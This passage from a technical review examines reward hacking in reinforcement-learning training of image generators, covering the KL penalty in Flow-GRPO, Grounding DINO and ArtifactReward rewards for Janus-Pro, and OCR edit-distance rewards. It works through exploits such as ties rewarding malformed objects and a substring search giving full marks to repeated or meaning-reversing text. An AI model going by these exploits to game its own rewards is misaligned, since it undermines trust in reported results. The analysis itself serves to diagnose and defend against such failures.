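Liu and colleagues' model with the KL penalty also reached 0.95, but it needed longer training. *GRPO-Guard* found that a penalty with $\beta$ at 0.04 made Flow-GRPO learn substantially more slowly on a text-rendering task. The penalty also adds computation, because the training program has to run the original network alongside the new one.

For this reason, Wang and Yu left the penalty out of most of their experiments, although they knew that it reduces reward hacking. For those experiments, they report that the score each model trained on went up, but they give no separate measure of the images. They write that a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better image, and they name reward hacking as an unresolved problem for methods of this kind.

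GenEval was the exception: leaving out the KL penalty led to much worse performance or model collapse, both with Flow-GRPO's way of adding noise and with the paper's own. After careful tuning, the paper set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.001 for its own method. Its table gives Flow-GRPO an overall score of 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it, although the six task scores without the penalty average only 0.94. Adding the penalty improved attribute binding the most, from 0.83 to 0.90.

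On this task the penalty raised the score, although the formula might suggest that it would lower the score in exchange for quality. A plausible explanation is that without the penalty, the policy drifts until its images are bad enough to confuse the detector or make training unstable, and the poor quality then starts to affect the reward. In Liu and colleagues' own runs, the scores tied and only the images differed. The benefit to quality also appears in a different family of generators. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a discrete flow model, which builds an image from a fixed vocabulary of tokens instead of continuous values, on the GenEval reward. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the model did significantly better on most of the other rewards measured on DrawBench.

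### Why the penalty differs from early stopping

Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty differs in practice from the simpler option of stopping training before the images deteriorate. If the penalty only slowed the policy down, early stopping would give the same result with less computation. But early stopping can only choose a point along the path that training takes without a penalty, where the GenEval score and the damage rise together, so a model that stops early enough to keep its image quality ends up with a lower score. The penalty changes that path, and their model trained with it reached 0.95 on GenEval with a DeQA score of 4.01, compared with 2.77 for the model without it at the same GenEval score.

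*GDRO* tracks a corrected score alongside the raw GenEval score, and treats Flow-GRPO as hacking the reward once the corrected score has peaked. Between steps 680 and 920, the raw score rose from 0.852 to 0.893 while the corrected score fell from 0.476 to 0.464. Stopping early, at step 680, would have given up that 0.041 gain in raw score, some of which may have been real improvement. *GRPO-Guard* similarly objects that early stopping may end training while the policy still has something to learn.

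Early stopping also requires a measure of quality separate from the training reward, because the GenEval score keeps rising and so can't be used to decide when to stop. Choosing $\beta$ for the KL penalty requires such a measure too. Liu and colleagues could not have identified their run with the penalty as the better one from the GenEval score alone.

### Why the penalty does not correct the verifier

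In the slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as overfitting to an imperfect reward model and offer the KL penalty as the solution. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, but it doesn't correct the reward. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three giraffes and a smear that the detector counts as the fourth still receives the full reward. The penalty helps only insofar as the original model rarely drew such smears.

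The comparison does not estimate how many of the 95% of images that pass GenEval are wrong, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the run with the penalty. On DrawBench, that run's images look on average about as good as the original model's and fit their prompts somewhat better. Liu and colleagues also tested it on objects missing from the training prompts and on a separate benchmark, which gives some evidence about whether the skills are real. But wrong images can be sharp, varied and close to what the original model would have drawn, and the penalty does not discourage such images. *DenseGRPO* suggests a larger reward model as one possible remedy, which would at least change where the errors come from.

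## Janus-Pro trained on a Grounding DINO reward

The DeQA scores in the Flow-GRPO experiment respond mainly to blur, noise and damaged texture. An image without those faults can still show a bent tennis racket or a person with three arms. Hong and colleagues at UCLA looked for such malformed objects in images from Janus-Pro, a different type of generator, after training it on scores from the detector Grounding DINO. They also trained copies on other rewards, which helps show which faults are specific to the detector reward.

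### The generator and the training runs

Janus-Pro generates an image autoregressively, as a sequence of tokens that each represent a small patch. It samples each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and a decoder turns the full sequence into an image. Because each token already has a probability that training can raise or lower, GRPO works without the noise that Flow-GRPO has to add.

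The main experiments use the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters (1B), and a second set uses the 7B version. The prompts and the detector reward come from *T2I-R1*, in which Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro-7B for 1,600 steps on 6,786 prompts about objects, their attributes and their relations. Hong and colleagues used the same prompts for about 3,000 steps. They trained one copy on the detector alone, one on HPS (a model that predicts which images people prefer), one on both, and one on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

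### The reward formula

Grounding DINO searches an image for whatever objects a text query names, whereas GenEval's detector has 80 fixed classes. Before training, a language model extracts the list of objects from each prompt. Jiang and colleagues then compute the reward as

$$R_{\text{Det}} = \begin{cases} 0.6\,R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_i d_i & \text{if the prompt gives a position} \\[4pt] \frac{1}{K}\sum_i c_i & \text{if it gives a number} \\[4pt] \frac{1}{K}\sum_i d_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

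where $K$ is the number of different objects in the prompt, $d_i$ is 1 if the detector finds object $i$ and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is 1 if the detected count of object $i$ is exactly right. (The paper prints $n$ for $K$ in the last two lines, apparently by mistake.)

The reward gives no partial credit for a wrong count. An image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0, whereas the GenEval reward would give it 0.75. Colours and materials don't affect the reward, so any chair satisfies "a wooden chair". When the prompt doesn't specify a number, a second bear isn't penalised and gives the detector another chance to find one.

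The spatial term is 1 if the objects lie in the right direction from each other and far enough apart, and 0 if the direction is wrong. If the direction is right but the objects are too close, the term is the overlap of their boxes divided by the total area the boxes cover. As written, this rewards the wrong thing, because two objects that almost coincide score higher than two that barely touch. The program may not follow this formula, since some of the scores that Hong and colleagues print don't fit it. For example, an image for "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair" scored 0.4, although a prompt with two objects and no stated position should allow only 0, 0.5 or 1.

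### What changed during training

When the 1B model was trained on the detector alone, its detector score rose steadily, but its HPS, DeQA and Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image is, all fell. In the model trained on HPS, preference and aesthetic scores rose, but objects matched the prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on both rewards gave steadier and more moderate gains.

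The size of these declines is hard to judge. Hong and colleagues' conference poster labels each curve as one score on one category of prompts, such as DeQA on spatial prompts or HPS on object prompts. For the 7B model, they report only that the detector-trained copy failed to improve on HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA, which is a weaker finding than a decline.

The detector-trained model's images became simpler, with the object in the centre. Hong and colleagues also describe them as flatter and less varied, which resembles the damage in Flow-GRPO's run without a KL penalty. Including a background does not increase the reward, so the reward would not preserve one.

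Jiang and colleagues trained their own model on a mixture of rewards from the detector, HPS and a visual question-answering model. They measured the variety of its images with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images in a set, using ten images per prompt. The score fell from 6.98 to 6.26 when the model generated images directly from the prompt, but rose to 8.20 when it first wrote a description of the image and training also optimized that description. The reward was the same in both cases, so the loss of variety depends on the generation procedure as well as the reward.

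Hong and colleagues also found malformed objects, including distorted rackets for a prompt about a cup above a tennis racket, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines, and a bear's head on a human body. The same kinds of fault appeared in all four training runs, including the one on HPS alone. The formula's tolerance of extra copies therefore does not fully explain the duplicates, since HPS has no such rule. A more general explanation is that none of these rewards reliably penalises a malformed object.

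### The test on 202 pairs

To test that explanation, Hong and colleagues used their 202 pairs of clean and flawed images. Both images in a pair answer the same prompt, and the labels come from human judgement. A reward earns 1 for a pair if it scores the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scores the flawed image higher. Grounding DINO's accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{46 + 0.5 \times 143 + 0}{202} = 0.58$$

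The detector's accuracy was only 0.58, mainly because it often gave the clean and flawed images the same score. A program that gave every image the same score would get 0.50. In the 59 pairs where the detector's scores differed, the clean image scored higher 46 times (78%). Correcting the 13 errors would raise accuracy only to 0.65, whereas resolving all the ties correctly would raise it to 0.94.

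Ties also harm training, because they reward flawed images as much as clean ones. Suppose a prompt asks for a person and a bear. In a group of eight images, five contain both and score 1, while three lack the bear and score 0.5. Two of the five complete images show fused bodies. Each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77, so training makes the fused bodies more likely along with the clean ones. The detector applied its rule correctly, since it found a person and a bear. Drawing more images for the prompt doesn't help if the fused bodies still score 1.

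Errors can still matter if they follow a pattern the policy can learn, and 13 pairs are too few to show one. The pairs were also hand-picked, so the 71% share of ties is not an estimate of how often ties occur in a training group.

ORM produces ties even more often than the detector does. The other four scorers in the table rarely or never produce ties, but only ImageReward is more accurate than the detector on these pairs.

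| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

DeQA performs at about chance level. This weakens the evidence from Flow-GRPO's run with a KL penalty, where a nearly unchanged DeQA score was one of the main signs that the images had kept their quality. The stable score suggests that the images stayed sharp and clean in texture, but it is weak evidence about malformed objects. ImageReward, which rose in that run, is a somewhat better guide.

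The table also shows why combining the detector with HPS doesn't remove the artifacts. When the detector gives both images the same score, HPS determines which one gets the higher reward, and its ranking of these pairs is close to random. Hong and colleagues print the scores for four of the pairs. In all four, the detector scores were tied and the HPS score was higher for the flawed image, so the combined reward would be higher for the flawed image too. In one pair the HPS scores were 0.2878 and 0.2893. If a whole group tied on the detector score, dividing by the standard deviation could turn even a gap that small into a full-sized advantage.

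Jiang and colleagues chose a mixture of rewards partly to prevent the model from hacking any one of them, but their results suggest that adding rewards doesn't always help. When they added ORM to the detector, HPS and the question-answering model, the score for spatial relations on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of multi-object prompts, fell from 0.338 to 0.280.

### A reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, an additional score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model. The model receives an image and a question about whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

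$$R_{\text{Artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers.

Only the wording of the question changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. A program collects images that the model misclassifies with the current question, has a language model work out what went wrong and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that do best on the labelled images. This takes about 200 examples. One of the resulting questions includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

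ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs, tied in 2 and scored the flawed one higher in 39, for an accuracy of 0.80. It scored the flawed image higher three times as often as the detector did, but its accuracy was far higher because it almost never tied. The 0.80 may be somewhat too high, since the paper doesn't make clear whether the examples used to tune ArtifactReward, the only scorer tuned this way, were separate from the 202 pairs.

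Hong and colleagues trained new copies of the model with ArtifactReward added and tested them on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival (mooncakes). GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, weighted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the overall score.

| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
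|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| 1B, detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| 1B, detector + HPS | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| 1B, detector + HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
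| 7B, detector + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.494 |

Adding ArtifactReward to the detector reward raised realism from 0.410 to 0.555 in the 1B model and from 0.517 to 0.630 in the 7B model. Consistency rose slightly in both. GPT-4o, which scored realism, comes from a different developer than Qwen and supplied no rewards during training, so the gain does not simply reflect ArtifactReward's own scoring.

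### Whether the detector-trained model hacked its reward

The first two rows of the table don't fit the paper's argument well. Hong and colleagues use the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires the images to get worse, but the 1B model trained on the detector alone beat the untrained model in every column, including realism and aesthetic quality. It also did better on two other benchmarks that use separately trained judges. Perceived image quality rose from 0.406 to 0.423 on LMM4LMM, and faithfulness rose from 0.764 to 0.783 on EvalAlign.

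The most likely explanation is that the 1B model started from a low level. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists overall WISE scores of 0.62 for Qwen-Image and 0.80 for GPT-Image-1, compared with 0.278 for the untrained 1B model. If a generator often fails to draw a recognisable object, learning to draw one can improve every rating, even if the scene becomes plainer. The 7B results fit this explanation. The detector reward raised the 7B model's consistency by 0.01 but lowered its realism by 0.03 and aesthetic quality by 0.01, leaving the overall score unchanged.

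These are small differences between single runs. WISE scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Jiang and colleagues report 0.35 for the untrained 7B model, while Hong and colleagues report 0.469 for the same model. That gap is more than twice the 1B model's gain from detector training. Comparisons within one table are safer, but a drop of 0.03 in realism is weak evidence of harm.

HPS, DeQA and Aesthetic Score were near or below chance on the artifact pairs, so their decline during training can't show that malformed objects became more common. These scores more likely fell because the pictures became plainer. ArtifactReward, the score most sensitive to artifacts, showed no meaningful increase in any of the original training runs, which means that training did not remove the artifacts. Showing that training added them would require counting flawed images before and after, and Hong and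 colleagues report no such count.

The choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the model used for testing) could also hide some damage. The HPS-trained 1B model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, but it still reached 0.359 on WISE, so the test presumably used a checkpoint from before the collapse. The paper doesn't specify which checkpoint of the detector-trained model it tested.

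Few human judgements of these images are available. Jiang and colleagues asked eight graduate students to rank images from four trained models by visual appeal alone, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. The model trained on three rewards averaged 2.06, the one trained on the detector and HPS averaged 1.94, and the one trained on the question-answering reward alone averaged 0.22. The fourth model, also trained on a single reward, averaged 1.78. The paper's appendix identifies that reward as the detector, but its table lists it as ORM. If the appendix is right, the students found the detector-trained images only slightly less appealing than those from the models trained on several rewards. The ranking didn't include the untrained model.

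This is therefore reward hacking in the looser sense, because an image with a fused body can earn the full detector reward, and the score can rise even if the model produces just as many fused bodies. In the stricter sense, reward hacking would mean that training made the model worse. There is little evidence of this in the 1B model, and only a hint of it in the 7B model's realism.

### Whether a policy could exploit ArtifactReward

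ArtifactReward's score depends only on the image, not the prompt, so a clean picture of an empty beach should score well for any request. The detector reward is supposed to stop the model from ignoring the prompt, but it may not always be strong enough. In one of the printed pairs, for a wooden table and a fabric hat, ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.91 and the flawed one 0.35. If training averaged the two rewards, as Jiang and colleagues do with theirs, the flawed image with both objects would get 0.67. An equally clean image with the hat missing would get 0.5 from the detector and about 0.71 on average, so leaving out the hat would get a higher reward than drawing it badly. Consistency on WISE rose when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, so the model doesn't seem to have left out objects on a large scale.

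A change of style is harder to rule out. *WISE* (2025) reserves its top realism mark for images that nobody could tell from real photographs. A policy could raise both ArtifactReward and the realism rating by making everything look more like a photograph, without repairing any hands. With HPS in the mixture, adding ArtifactReward lowered the 1B model's aesthetic rating from 0.596 to 0.521. Hong and colleagues plausibly attribute such drops to less exaggerated colour, but a general shift towards plain photographs would produce the same numbers. The rise in EvalAlign's faithfulness score, from 0.783 to 0.895 with the detector reward, is better evidence of real repairs. The instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles means that a policy could also benefit from making images more painterly, because a distorted limb may then pass as intentional.

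*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats excessive photorealism as a form of reward hacking that may not be apparent from a single image. The judging model therefore also sees an image that the original generator made for the same prompt, and assesses whether the trained generator's image is more photorealistic. For faults visible in one image, such as garbled text that nobody requested, the paper uses a direct check much like ArtifactReward.

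Exploitation may also take longer to appear than these experiments lasted. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a different learned reward and a held-out preference score rose together at first. With longer training, the held-out score stalled or fell, and the generator began adding unneeded people to scenes and drifting towards an anime style. *The Image as Its Own Reward* tries to prevent this by updating the reward model along with the generator, using reference images as examples of good output. ArtifactReward stays fixed during training, although its developers could label new failures and tune the question again.

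## Edit-distance OCR rewards and the text they produce

For prompts about lettering, the reward compares two strings of text instead of checking a list of objects. Liu and colleagues used such a reward to train a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write on signs. GPT-4o produced 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts for this task, each asking for a sign with certain words in quotation marks. The reward is

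$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

where $N_e$ is the edit distance between the text in the image and the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters inside the quotation marks. Liu and colleagues also use this reward as their measure of accuracy on the test prompts, so any fault it misses in training it also misses in the test.

### How the program scores a sign

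Flow-GRPO's scoring program turns the image into a string, a step the formula doesn't specify. Another project keeps a copy of the program as *Pref-Restoration / DiffusionNFT / flow_grpo / ocr.py*. As in the *DualHeads* set-up, the program joins everything that PaddleOCR reads with a confidence above 0 into one string. It then removes spaces from both the recognised text and the requested text and puts them in lower case. If the requested text appears anywhere in the recognised text, the program sets the edit distance to 0 and the image gets full marks. Otherwise it computes the edit distance and caps it at the length of the requested text, which keeps the reward from falling below 0.

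The published formula has no such search. For a prompt that asks for "OPEN LATE" (eight letters without the space), the table compares the program's reward with the one the formula would give for the same cleaned-up strings.

| Text on the sign | Published formula | Released program |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN LATE | 1 | 1 |
| OPEN LANE | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Open late | 1 | 1 |
| OPEN LATE OPEN LATE | 0 | 1 |
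| NOT OPEN LATE | 0.625 | 1 |
| OPEN LATE ON FRIDAYS | 0 | 1 |
| OPEN UNTIL LATE | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| LATE OPEN | 0 | 0 |

One wrong letter lowers the reward by an eighth, while wrong capitals don't affect it, but only because of the clean-up, which the paper doesn't mention. If the formula counted capitals and the space, "Open late" would differ from the requested "OPEN LATE" in seven of nine characters and score 0.22.

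The two columns differ when the sign contains the whole phrase with extra text before or after it. The program then gives full marks, even if the extra text reverses the meaning, as in "NOT OPEN LATE". It also gives full marks when the requested text is part of a longer word, such as "WHOLESALE" when the prompt asks for "SALE". Extra text in the middle of the phrase still lowers the score because it breaks the match.

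The program also scores only the first quoted string in a prompt. This makes no difference for Liu and colleagues' signs, which have one string each. But if a prompt asked for a poster with "SUMMER SALE" at the top and "HALF PRICE" at the bottom, the second line wouldn't affect the reward.

The copy may differ from the version that produced the published results. Its tools match the official ones, since the project's installation instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, call for PaddleOCR and the same edit-distance package. Other software has also adopted the search. VeRL-Omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026), part of a training library, applies the same rule to text transcribed by a vision-language model, and VeRL-Omni's *Quickstart* uses Flow-GRPO's text prompts. By default, the vision-language model transcribes with some randomness, so the same image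 can get different scores on different readings. If Liu and colleagues measured their test accuracy using the search, a sign with the phrase painted five times would count as perfectly accurate.

### When a second copy pays

A policy doesn't necessarily gain by repeating a phrase, even when the reward doesn't penalize repeats. Let $p$ be the probability that PaddleOCR reads one copy of the phrase exactly right, and $q$ the partial credit for a single misspelt copy. The average reward for a sign with one copy is $p + (1-p)\,q$.

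With two copies, the sign earns 1 if either is right. If both are misspelt but about the right length, the recognised text is twice as long as the request, and the edit distance reaches the cap. The reward is then 0. The average for two independent copies is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^2 = p + (1-p)\,p$$

so a second copy pays when $p$ is greater than $q$. If the usual mistake is one wrong letter in eight, $q$ is 0.875, and a policy gains from repeating the phrase only once it spells more than 87.5% of copies correctly. If mistakes are worse and $q$ is 0.5, the threshold is lower. A policy that spells 80% of copies correctly would then raise its average from 0.90 to 0.96 by painting the phrase twice.

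The incentive therefore tends to appear late in training, once spelling has improved. The gain is small but can still matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences when the scores are close. Other researchers have reported text spreading over the image during OCR training. This is consistent with a rule that doesn't penalize extra text, but it doesn't prove that the rule is the cause.

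A generator had already exploited repetition before Flow-GRPO existed. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, built a system called SIGIL that redraws the lettering of a film poster in another language, one character at a time. Their first reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to the requested character. The generator learned to draw several small copies of the letter instead of a single one. Choi and colleagues then multiplied the reward by

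$$d(n) = e^{-(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of characters the OCR model detects. One letter keeps the full reward, two letters keep 37% of it and three keep 14%. The count comes from the same OCR model as the reward, so a copy that the model overlooks still costs nothing.

The letters may have been small because of a weakness in the OCR model. Choi and colleagues shrank their finished images to 25 by 25 pixels before testing them, because OCR models couldn't interpret larger characters. If the model used for the reward had the same limitation, it would have recognised small letters more easily than letters that filled the image.

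With the count penalty, training on the OCR reward raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.72 on English characters and from 0.22 to 0.66 on Korean ones. Choi and colleagues measured this with a different OCR model from the one used for the reward, so the gain can't come entirely from quirks of the reward model, although the two models may share some. The similarity between the generated characters and the original lettering on the posters hardly changed, so the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to have come with much loss of style.

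Flow-GRPO's published formula gives "OPEN LATE" painted twice a score of 0, so it would have prevented this kind of repetition without a separate penalty. The search in the released program removes that protection, but it also has a legitimate use. A street scene may contain a shop name or a number plate as well as the requested sign, and the formula would penalise both even though neither is a mistake.

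### What happens to the rest of the picture

The scoring program includes an example prompt that describes the New York skyline with "Hello World" written in fireworks in the sky. A white page with those two words in black type would get full marks, because the score doesn't depend on the skyline, the fireworks, or the size, position and style of the letters.

The reward also doesn't require text that a person can easily read. Since any confidence above 0 counts, faint lettering in a corner earns the full reward if PaddleOCR reads it correctly. An OCR model can even read a malformed letter as the correct one, and then the score reflects neither the spelling error nor the ugly shape. The opposite error occurs when PaddleOCR can't read an ornate neon script that a person can.

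Mistakes of this second kind push a policy towards simpler images, as missed detections may have done in the GenEval run. If PaddleOCR reads plain block capitals more reliably than letters made of fireworks, training will favour the block capitals.

*GDRO* describes this result in images from Flow-GRPO. The model made the text larger, bolder and straighter, while other elements of the scene became less prominent or disappeared. The paper distinguishes this gradual loss of detail under the OCR reward from the collapse it found under the GenEval reward. Its evidence is a set of sample images chosen to show the advantages of a competing method, so it doesn't establish how often these changes occur.

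The scoring program may add to the pressure for straight text because it switches off PaddleOCR's angle classifier, which handles upside-down lettering. SIGIL's generator drew smaller letters and Flow-GRPO's drew larger ones, which suggests that the direction of the size change depends on what the OCR model can read easily.

### Accuracy and quality in Flow-GRPO's text run

Liu and colleagues again trained one model with a KL penalty (weight $\beta = 0.04$) and one without. They measured accuracy on the 1,000 test signs and the other scores on DrawBench. The Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image is, using the same predictor that Hong and colleagues used for Janus-Pro.

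| Model | OCR accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |

The gain in accuracy is large, but 0.92 is an average of partial credits, not the share of signs that are right. For 1,000 signs with eight-letter phrases, the average would be 0.92 if 920 were perfect and 80 unreadable, or if 360 were perfect and 640 each had one wrong letter. A shopkeeper could use far fewer signs in the second case. Liu and colleagues don't report the share of signs with no mistakes, which would distinguish between the two.

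Without the penalty, DeQA fell by 0.41, compared with 1.30 in the GenEval run. The damage may be milder because text must have clean strokes to be legible to an OCR model, so the reward preserves some of the image's sharpness. In a related result, Liu and colleagues found that adding too much noise at each training step degraded the images until the reward fell to zero and training failed. Any such protection covers only the lettering, and the losses in DeQA and ImageReward show that the rest of the image can deteriorate long before the text becomes unreadable.

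With the penalty, DeQA stayed at the original model's level and ImageReward rose slightly. As with the GenEval run, these averages are weak evidence of how the model handles the kind of prompt used in training, because most DrawBench prompts don't ask for text. To detect the behavior that *GDRO* describes, someone would have to judge the scenery in images generated from prompts that do.

Some of the skill carries over to other text prompts. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) found that OCR-trained models still outperform the original model on harder text prompts, though the lead shrinks when each model generates many images per prompt.

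### Human judges and reference images

*The Image as Its Own Reward* reports human judgements of models trained on an OCR reward. In its experiment with Stable Diffusion 3 and Flow-GRPO's text prompts, Flow-GRPO raised OCR accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Experts then compared pairs of images for aesthetics, image quality and fit with the prompt. They rated the Flow-GRPO model below the original on aesthetics and quality, despite its higher OCR accuracy.

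This run apparently had no KL penalty, since the paper lists a version with the penalty separately. That version reached an accuracy of only 0.80 and, according to the paper, had worse visual quality. Liu and colleagues also used the penalty but reached 0.92 with nearly unchanged quality scores. The difference may come from the penalty's weight or the length of training. The paper notes that a large weight holds back learning and a small one doesn't prevent hacking.

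The paper's method, Adv-GRPO, normally updates the reward model along with the generator, but a fixed rule such as the OCR reward has nothing to retrain. For rule-based rewards, Adv-GRPO uses a weighted sum instead:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{rule}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g, x_r)$$

Here $R_{\text{rule}}$ is the OCR reward. The second term uses CLIP to score how closely the policy's image, $x_g$, resembles $x_r$, a reference picture for the same prompt. Qwen-Image, another image generator, generated eight reference images per prompt.

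The second term separates images that the OCR reward scores equally. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.7 and two signs are both spelt correctly, one on a detailed shop front with a similarity of 0.8 to the reference gets a reward of 0.94, while one on a blank background with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.88. When every sign in a group is spelt correctly, the similarity term alone determines which images training reinforces, so the model continues to learn about the scene after it has learned to spell. Spelling still counts for more in this example, since one wrong letter in eight lowers the reward by 0.0875 and the blank background lowers it by only 0.06.

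Adv-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's OCR accuracy of 0.91, and the experts preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's on all three criteria, choosing them in 85.3% of comparisons for aesthetics. Against the original Stable Diffusion 3, it won 77.6% of comparisons for fit with the prompt but still lost slightly on aesthetics, so it reduced the damage from the OCR reward but did not eliminate it.

The precision of these percentages is unclear because the main text describes 12,000 judgements from 12 experts over ten model comparisons, while the appendix describes 100 questions with three annotations each, or 300 in total. The 85.3% to 14.7% gap probably reflects a real preference even if the sample was small, but the slight aesthetic loss against the original model may not.

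Part of the improvement may also come from imitation. The similarity term rewards the policy for producing images like Qwen-Image's, and if experts like Qwen-Image's style, they will prefer the result whether or not the reward prevents hacking. That is fine for someone who only wants better signs, but the method needs good reference images for each prompt, and the policy may reproduce the tendencies of the model that made them.

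Adding a preference model instead of reference images worked less well. When the researchers trained Flow-GRPO on the OCR reward and PickScore together, OCR accuracy again reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, just below the untrained model's 21.70. The OCR reward seems to have dominated the sum. According to the paper, the right weights are hard to find because rewards respond differently to the same change in an image.

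Another experiment in the paper used no text reader in training. A small classifier, built on the general-purpose vision network DINO, was trained to distinguish generated images from the references. The generator was rewarded for images that the classifier classified as references. OCR accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Because PaddleOCR played no part in the reward, the generator had no opportunity to exploit its errors. The gain is much smaller than the gain from training on the OCR reward, but it is easier to interpret as better lettering.

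### A reward with three terms

Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, designed an OCR reward that deals with several of these weaknesses in the scoring rule itself. They trained NextFlow, a generator that first produces a coarse grid of image tokens and then increasingly fine ones. PaddleOCR reads the image and returns a list of words, each with a confidence. The reward is

$$R = \text{Comp} + \text{Sim} - \text{Pen}$$

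Completeness (Comp) scores each requested word by its OCR confidence if it appears exactly, and 0 if it is missing or misspelt, then averages the scores. If a word appears several times, only the lowest confidence among the copies counts, so extra copies can never raise the term and a blurred copy lowers it. The repeated letters in SIGIL's images would have brought no benefit under this rule.

Similarity (Sim) finds the closest match for each requested word and multiplies its spelling similarity by the OCR confidence. Completeness alone gives no credit for "LANE" when the prompt asks for "LATE", so a group of near misses would provide little training signal. Similarity gives "LANE" three quarters of its confidence. The confidence weighting also means that a word PaddleOCR can barely read scores lower than a clear one, whereas Flow-GRPO's program can score them equally.

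The penalty (Pen) makes surplus and missing text costly:

$$\text{Pen} = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{BagDist}}{\text{total characters in both texts}}$$

BagDist compares how often each character occurs in the two texts, regardless of order. It is usually defined as the number of characters each text has in excess of the other, whichever is larger. The next table shows the full reward for "OPEN LATE", with a confidence of 0.95 for every word except in the faint sign, where it is 0.50.

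| Text on the sign | Completeness | Similarity | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN LATE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.90 |
| OPEN LATE OPEN LATE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| NOT OPEN LATE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| OPEN LANE | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| LATE OPEN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.90 |
| OPEN LATE, faint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Painting the phrase twice now lowers the reward, but by much less than a wrong letter does. If the first copy on a sign reads "OPEN LANE", adding a second, correct copy still raises the reward from 1.27 to 1.70. The penalty never exceeds 0.6, however much surplus text the image contains. A sign that reads "NOT OPEN LATE" loses only 0.09, because the penalty depends on the number of characters, not their meaning.

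"LATE OPEN" gets the maximum score because none of the three terms checks word order. Flow-GRPO's program gives it 0. Ignoring order helps with scattered layouts, where PaddleOCR can return the parts in a different order than a person would read them. But a policy could also jumble a long sentence without losing any reward.

In the last row, a correct but faint sign scores lower than a misspelt one that PaddleOCR reads with high confidence. Weighting by confidence discourages barely legible text, but it also rewards anything that raises PaddleOCR's confidence, even when the spelling is already perfect. If large, bold, straight letters do that, this reward encourages the tendency that *GDRO* describes more strongly than Flow-GRPO's reward does.

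Sun and colleagues trained on up to 19,200 prompts that were separate from the test sets. On CVTG-2K, a benchmark for rendering text in images, the share of words spelt correctly rose from 0.554 to 0.784, and an edit-distance measure of similarity rose from 0.782 to 0.908. The edit-distance measure gives partial credit for misspelt words, and the untrained model's score on it was far higher than its share of correct words.

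The experiments don't show how much each term contributed, because the paper compares training methods, not rewards. One part of the training method may also protect the rest of the scene, because it concentrates updates on the image tokens responsible for the areas that determine the reward, such as the boxes around the text. CLIPScore, which measures how well the whole image matches the prompt, rose slightly, from 0.807 to 0.822. The scenes therefore probably didn't disappear, but CLIPScore might hardly change if the same street had a larger and plainer sign.

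## TextPecker and malformed letters that OCR reads as correct

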